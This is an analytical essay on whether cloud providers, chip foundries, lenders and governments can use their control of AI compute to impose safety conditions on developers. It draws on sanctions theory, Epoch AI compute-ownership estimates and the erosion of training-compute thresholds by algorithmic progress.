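In AI, the cloud market looks more like oil, and TSMC looks more like SWIFT. Drezner (2020) argues in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that a country can end its dependence on one partner more easily than its dependence on a whole network. Similarly, OpenAI negotiated its way out of Microsoft's exclusive rights in about 15 months, because only Microsoft had to agree. To leave TSMC, a developer would need another foundry, new chip layouts and packaging, and possibly new memory contracts.

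Edward Fishman, a sanctions expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a similar point, that the biggest trading partner is not necessarily hard to replace. The United States is the world's largest importer but takes only about 13% of global imports, so a country shut out completely could still sell to nearly 90% of the world economy. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which gives it much more power over buyers.

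### What happens when someone uses the power

Farrell and Newman expect targets to build ways around a hub once its owner uses it against them. Their chip-industry example is ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that the United States cut off from American suppliers in 2018. In response, China's government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. Drezner writes that China weakened its own long-run leverage in the same way by withholding rare earths from Japan in 2010, though it seems to have won that dispute. Small Wars Journal's *Economic War Comes of Age* (2026) describes Fishman's latest essay as a warning against overusing such leverage.

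Drezner also doubts how much these threats achieve. He describes Russia's results from using its pipelines as leverage as uneven, and says that American sanctions nearly bankrupted ZTE and the Russian aluminum company Rusal without Washington meaning to. A threat is hard to use for a modest demand, such as an extra month of testing, if carrying it out could do far more damage than planned.

This research is mainly about governments. Companies have hardly tried setting safety conditions, so the theory can only suggest what would happen if they did.

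Developers would probably accept small conditions from their suppliers and leave over large ones. Farrell and Newman argue that members stay in a network until the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, and they add in a footnote that this applies to companies too. xAI accepted power cuts of a few hours a year in return for a grid connection. A cloud provider could probably make an outside safety test a condition of service if the test took days and cost a tiny fraction of the rent. If it asked a developer to hold back a model for six months, the developer would start looking for another provider.

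The theory also suggests that a foundry would take the longest to work around. Drezner notes that industries with huge fixed costs are generally less vulnerable to disruption, and a foundry's are among the largest of any business. But TSMC usually can't single out one developer, and the cloud providers that can are easier to replace.

AI developers spread their purchases across suppliers and designed their own chips because they feared shortages and high prices, even though no supplier had used its position to enforce safety. This contradicts Drezner's prediction that when a central power leaves its leverage unused, others relax and become more dependent on it. It also weakens the usual case for saving leverage for an emergency, because a supplier that holds back to keep its customers dependent may lose them within three years anyway.

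### Who owns the world's AI compute

The large cloud companies' position has strengthened, measured by how much AI compute they own. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had increased their combined share of the world total to 71% by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to around 5 million H100s, mostly in its own TPUs. Meta holds about a tenth, which leaves a little over a third for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle combined.

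These three companies matter most for supplier leverage because they rent out a lot of compute and are not among the leading developers. Google also rents out compute, but it competes with its customers.

Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total, and their share has been falling. That excludes smuggled chips and machines they rent abroad.

Few independent developers own much compute. xAI was the only large one that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and SpaceX has since bought xAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each developer used in December 2025, regardless of who owned it. The last column shows the median divided by 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's rough estimate of the compute that was running worldwide.

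| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

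Together they used about 38% of the world's AI compute. The rest was used for other things, such as choosing advertisements or running smaller companies' models. A developer that lost a supplier at the end of 2025 could in principle have outbid some of those users. If OpenAI had lost 40% of its machines, it would have needed about 4% of the world's AI compute to replace them.

That will get harder if OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles to 40% in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If they split the 40% evenly, either company would have to find 8% of the world's compute to replace the same loss.

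Growth on this scale would also make suppliers more dependent on AI developers. If two customers used 40% of all AI compute, a cloud company that refused one of them would struggle to find another customer that needed as many machines. Oracle already has this problem with OpenAI. Each side could probably do the other more harm, and neither would want to start a conflict.

Epoch AI's figures stop at the end of 2025, before SpaceX began renting out computing capacity and before most of the new data centers opened. They also measure chips by their theoretical top speed. The ownership figures are still the best available check on the announcements of 2025 and 2026. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic no longer depended on particular cloud companies, but they still depended on cloud companies in general.

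### Better algorithms and fixed thresholds

Compute can become less useful as a control even if no developer changes supplier, because better algorithms get the same ability from fewer calculations.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. It then uses three families of Meta's Llama models, with the same training recipe within each family, to estimate how much ability rises with compute alone. It attributes the rest of the progress at the frontier to better algorithms. By its central estimate, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

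This matters for any rule based on the size of a training run, including the proposal that cloud providers refuse large runs without a certificate. A common threshold is 10^26 operations. After a number of years, a model that once needed that much would need

10^26 ÷ (yearly improvement)^(number of years)

If the requirement falls sixfold a year, it falls by a factor of 36 in two years. The table compares this with other rates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the threefold rate, which is an earlier estimate.

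| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|
| None (low end of Ho and colleagues' range) | 10^26 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 50 times (high end) | 4 × 10^22 |

If an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed at the precision often used for training, a run of 10^26 operations would keep about 32,000 of them busy for 90 days. Two years later, at the central estimate, about 900 would be enough. Many cloud companies could supply 900 chips without noticing anything unusual. The November 2026 export rule lets data centers abroad serve Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 760 H100s without a license. By late 2028, three and a half months on that many chips might be enough to train a model that takes 10^26 operations today.

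The estimates vary too widely for the exact figure to be reliable. Ho and colleagues also assume that algorithms improve equally for small and large training runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help very little in small runs and much more in large ones. A small company might therefore get less than the sixfold gain, and 900 chips could be too few.

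Still, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were below the threshold of 10^26 training operations, including some that set new performance records. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish added that a rule based only on 10^26 could miss capable models. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. At sixfold a year, that tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress.

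Other ways of measuring the first stage of training have problems too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to base limits partly on how well a model predicts text before its later training. Three successive Claude Sonnet models scored almost the same on that measure, but Anthropic's index of their final abilities rose from 130 to 140. Anthropic would rather have independent evaluators test what the finished models can do. A cloud company could make such a test a condition of service, but it would need access to the model to run the test itself.

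### Why frontier developers still need more compute

A frontier developer that becomes six times as efficient still keeps buying machines, because its rivals make similar gains and it uses its own to train a better model. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Hourly chip rental prices also rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, a sign that customers can't do without the chips.

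Developers also need compute to find the better algorithms. The nonprofit evaluator METR attributed 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half once the growth in Anthropic's research compute is taken into account. He uses a model in which

research progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

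The formula gives a rough estimate of how much a refusal would slow research. A developer that split its spending as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026 could lose 40% of its compute and still serve every customer by halving its research compute. If its researchers and AI agents were otherwise as productive as before, progress would slow by about 27%. After a year, the developer would be a little over three months behind where it would have been. A company could survive that delay, though it would be a serious loss in a close race.

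Algorithmic progress hardly weakens a supplier's leverage over Anthropic or OpenAI, which want as much compute as they can get. But it greatly weakens control over everyone else, because a company a few years behind the frontier can reach today's abilities with a small number of rented machines.

### Is the window closing?

People who want suppliers to act on safety could argue that suppliers should do so now, before developers need them less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, makes a version of this argument. It calls Anthropic's figures very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because dangerous models may soon need too little compute to be monitored. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, and that the strongest ones probably used more than 10^26 operations.

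Some opportunities for outside leverage are gone. Microsoft has given up exclusive rights that it could have used. Google and Amazon have signed contracts with Anthropic that run to 2033 and 2036, and neither has disclosed a safety condition.

But a developer that keeps growing has to keep signing new contracts. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 GW of capacity and expects more than 10 GW in 2027. Whoever finances its planned campus in Georgia can still ask for concessions before agreeing. Each signed contract ends one chance to negotiate, but the next brings another, at least while developers are growing this fast and can't pay for all their expansion themselves. Companies that rely on compute thresholds have a stronger reason to act quickly.

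### Leverage that changes hands

Farrell and Newman now see more and more countries holding this kind of power. Their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The Weaponized World Economy", describes a world in which America's rivals have chokepoints of their own. Similarly, an AI developer that escapes one supplier could give another the leverage the first one lost.

The cases mostly suggest that outside leverage is shifting between companies rather than shrinking. OpenAI's in-house chip moves some of its dependence from Nvidia to Broadcom. SpaceX avoided relying on cloud companies, then became a cloud provider itself, and it can take back the machines Anthropic uses. Even Google depends on TSMC to make its TPUs.

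For safety, though, it matters a lot who holds the leverage. In 2021, Microsoft could examine a model before release and had staff assigned to do so. TSMC sees only a chip design and an order. SpaceX can single out Anthropic but also competes with it. Total leverage may not have fallen much, but companies that could use it well now hold less of it.

Outside leverage can also disappear without passing to anyone else. If chips from AMD, Intel and several in-house programs became good substitutes for Nvidia's, a refusal by any one seller would do a developer little harm. Anthropic's investors are already close to that position, because dozens of funds want to buy its shares and no single fund has much leverage.

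### Suppliers without the will

Perhaps suppliers were never going to use their leverage this way. The closest published argument is about governments. Drezner's introduction cites the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, who observes that the opportunity and the willingness to use this kind of power do not always coincide.

The record in AI fits that description well. Microsoft had the best opportunity of any supplier and traded it for cloud purchases and technology rights. Broadcom and Amazon attached conditions to their money, but none of the publicly known conditions concern AI safety. When the Pentagon pressed contractors to cut Anthropic off, the three big cloud companies did only what the formal order required. Musk, the only supplier who publicly threatened to withdraw over harm to humanity, is a competitor of the customer he threatened.

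On this view, the moves toward independence did little harm to safety, because nobody would have used the leverage they removed. I think this explains the last few years better than the idea that outsiders are running out of time to use their leverage.

The record so far is a weaker guide to the next few years. Drezner's history of financial sanctions describes US Treasury officials who resisted using the country's central place in world finance because they thought it would backfire, and who were later surprised by how well it worked. Suppliers could also change their minds, and a serious accident might prompt them to, as might a court ruling that made a cloud company liable for what a customer's model did. Lenders are the most likely to move first, since a bank that loses its guarantor has to consider whether a disaster would stop the rent payments. But they would care about the disasters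 that threaten repayment, and nobody has yet shown them that a safety test predicts those.

### What governments could do with it

Farrell and Newman's theory most naturally implies that only governments can use the leverage that remains. Power over a hub requires both legal authority and a good position, and a private supplier has only the position. Heim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning, since most of their proposal has cloud companies enforcing government rules.

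If Oracle alone refuses to supply a developer, Amazon can make the sale instead, but a government could pass a law that binds both companies. A law could also cover the models that Google or SpaceX trains in its own data centers, which no supplier's conditions cover.

The export controls show that a government can withhold supplies for years despite the lost sales. But they have also led China to build substitutes that will reduce America's leverage later, as Farrell and Newman would expect.

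Governments may also lack the will to use their leverage to make AI safer. The US government had real power over Abu Dhabi's chips and used it to limit China's influence and attract investment. It sided with xAI in the lawsuit over the company's gas turbines, and the Pentagon penalized Anthropic after the company asked for limits on how the military used Claude. A government could also demand things that make AI more dangerous.

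The United States also doesn't yet have the institutions to use this leverage at home. It can withhold Nvidia's chips from a data center in Abu Dhabi through a licensing agency with decades of experience, but OpenAI needs no such license to train a model in Texas. Farrell and Newman found something similar with the internet, where the government had the hubs within its reach but no legal means of making them cut anyone off. Cloud companies can still provide information, which is the other half of the leverage. A government could require them to report each customer's usage long before it was ready to order them to refuse service. Even this monitoring would get harder as developers spread their work over more providers and run more of it themselves.
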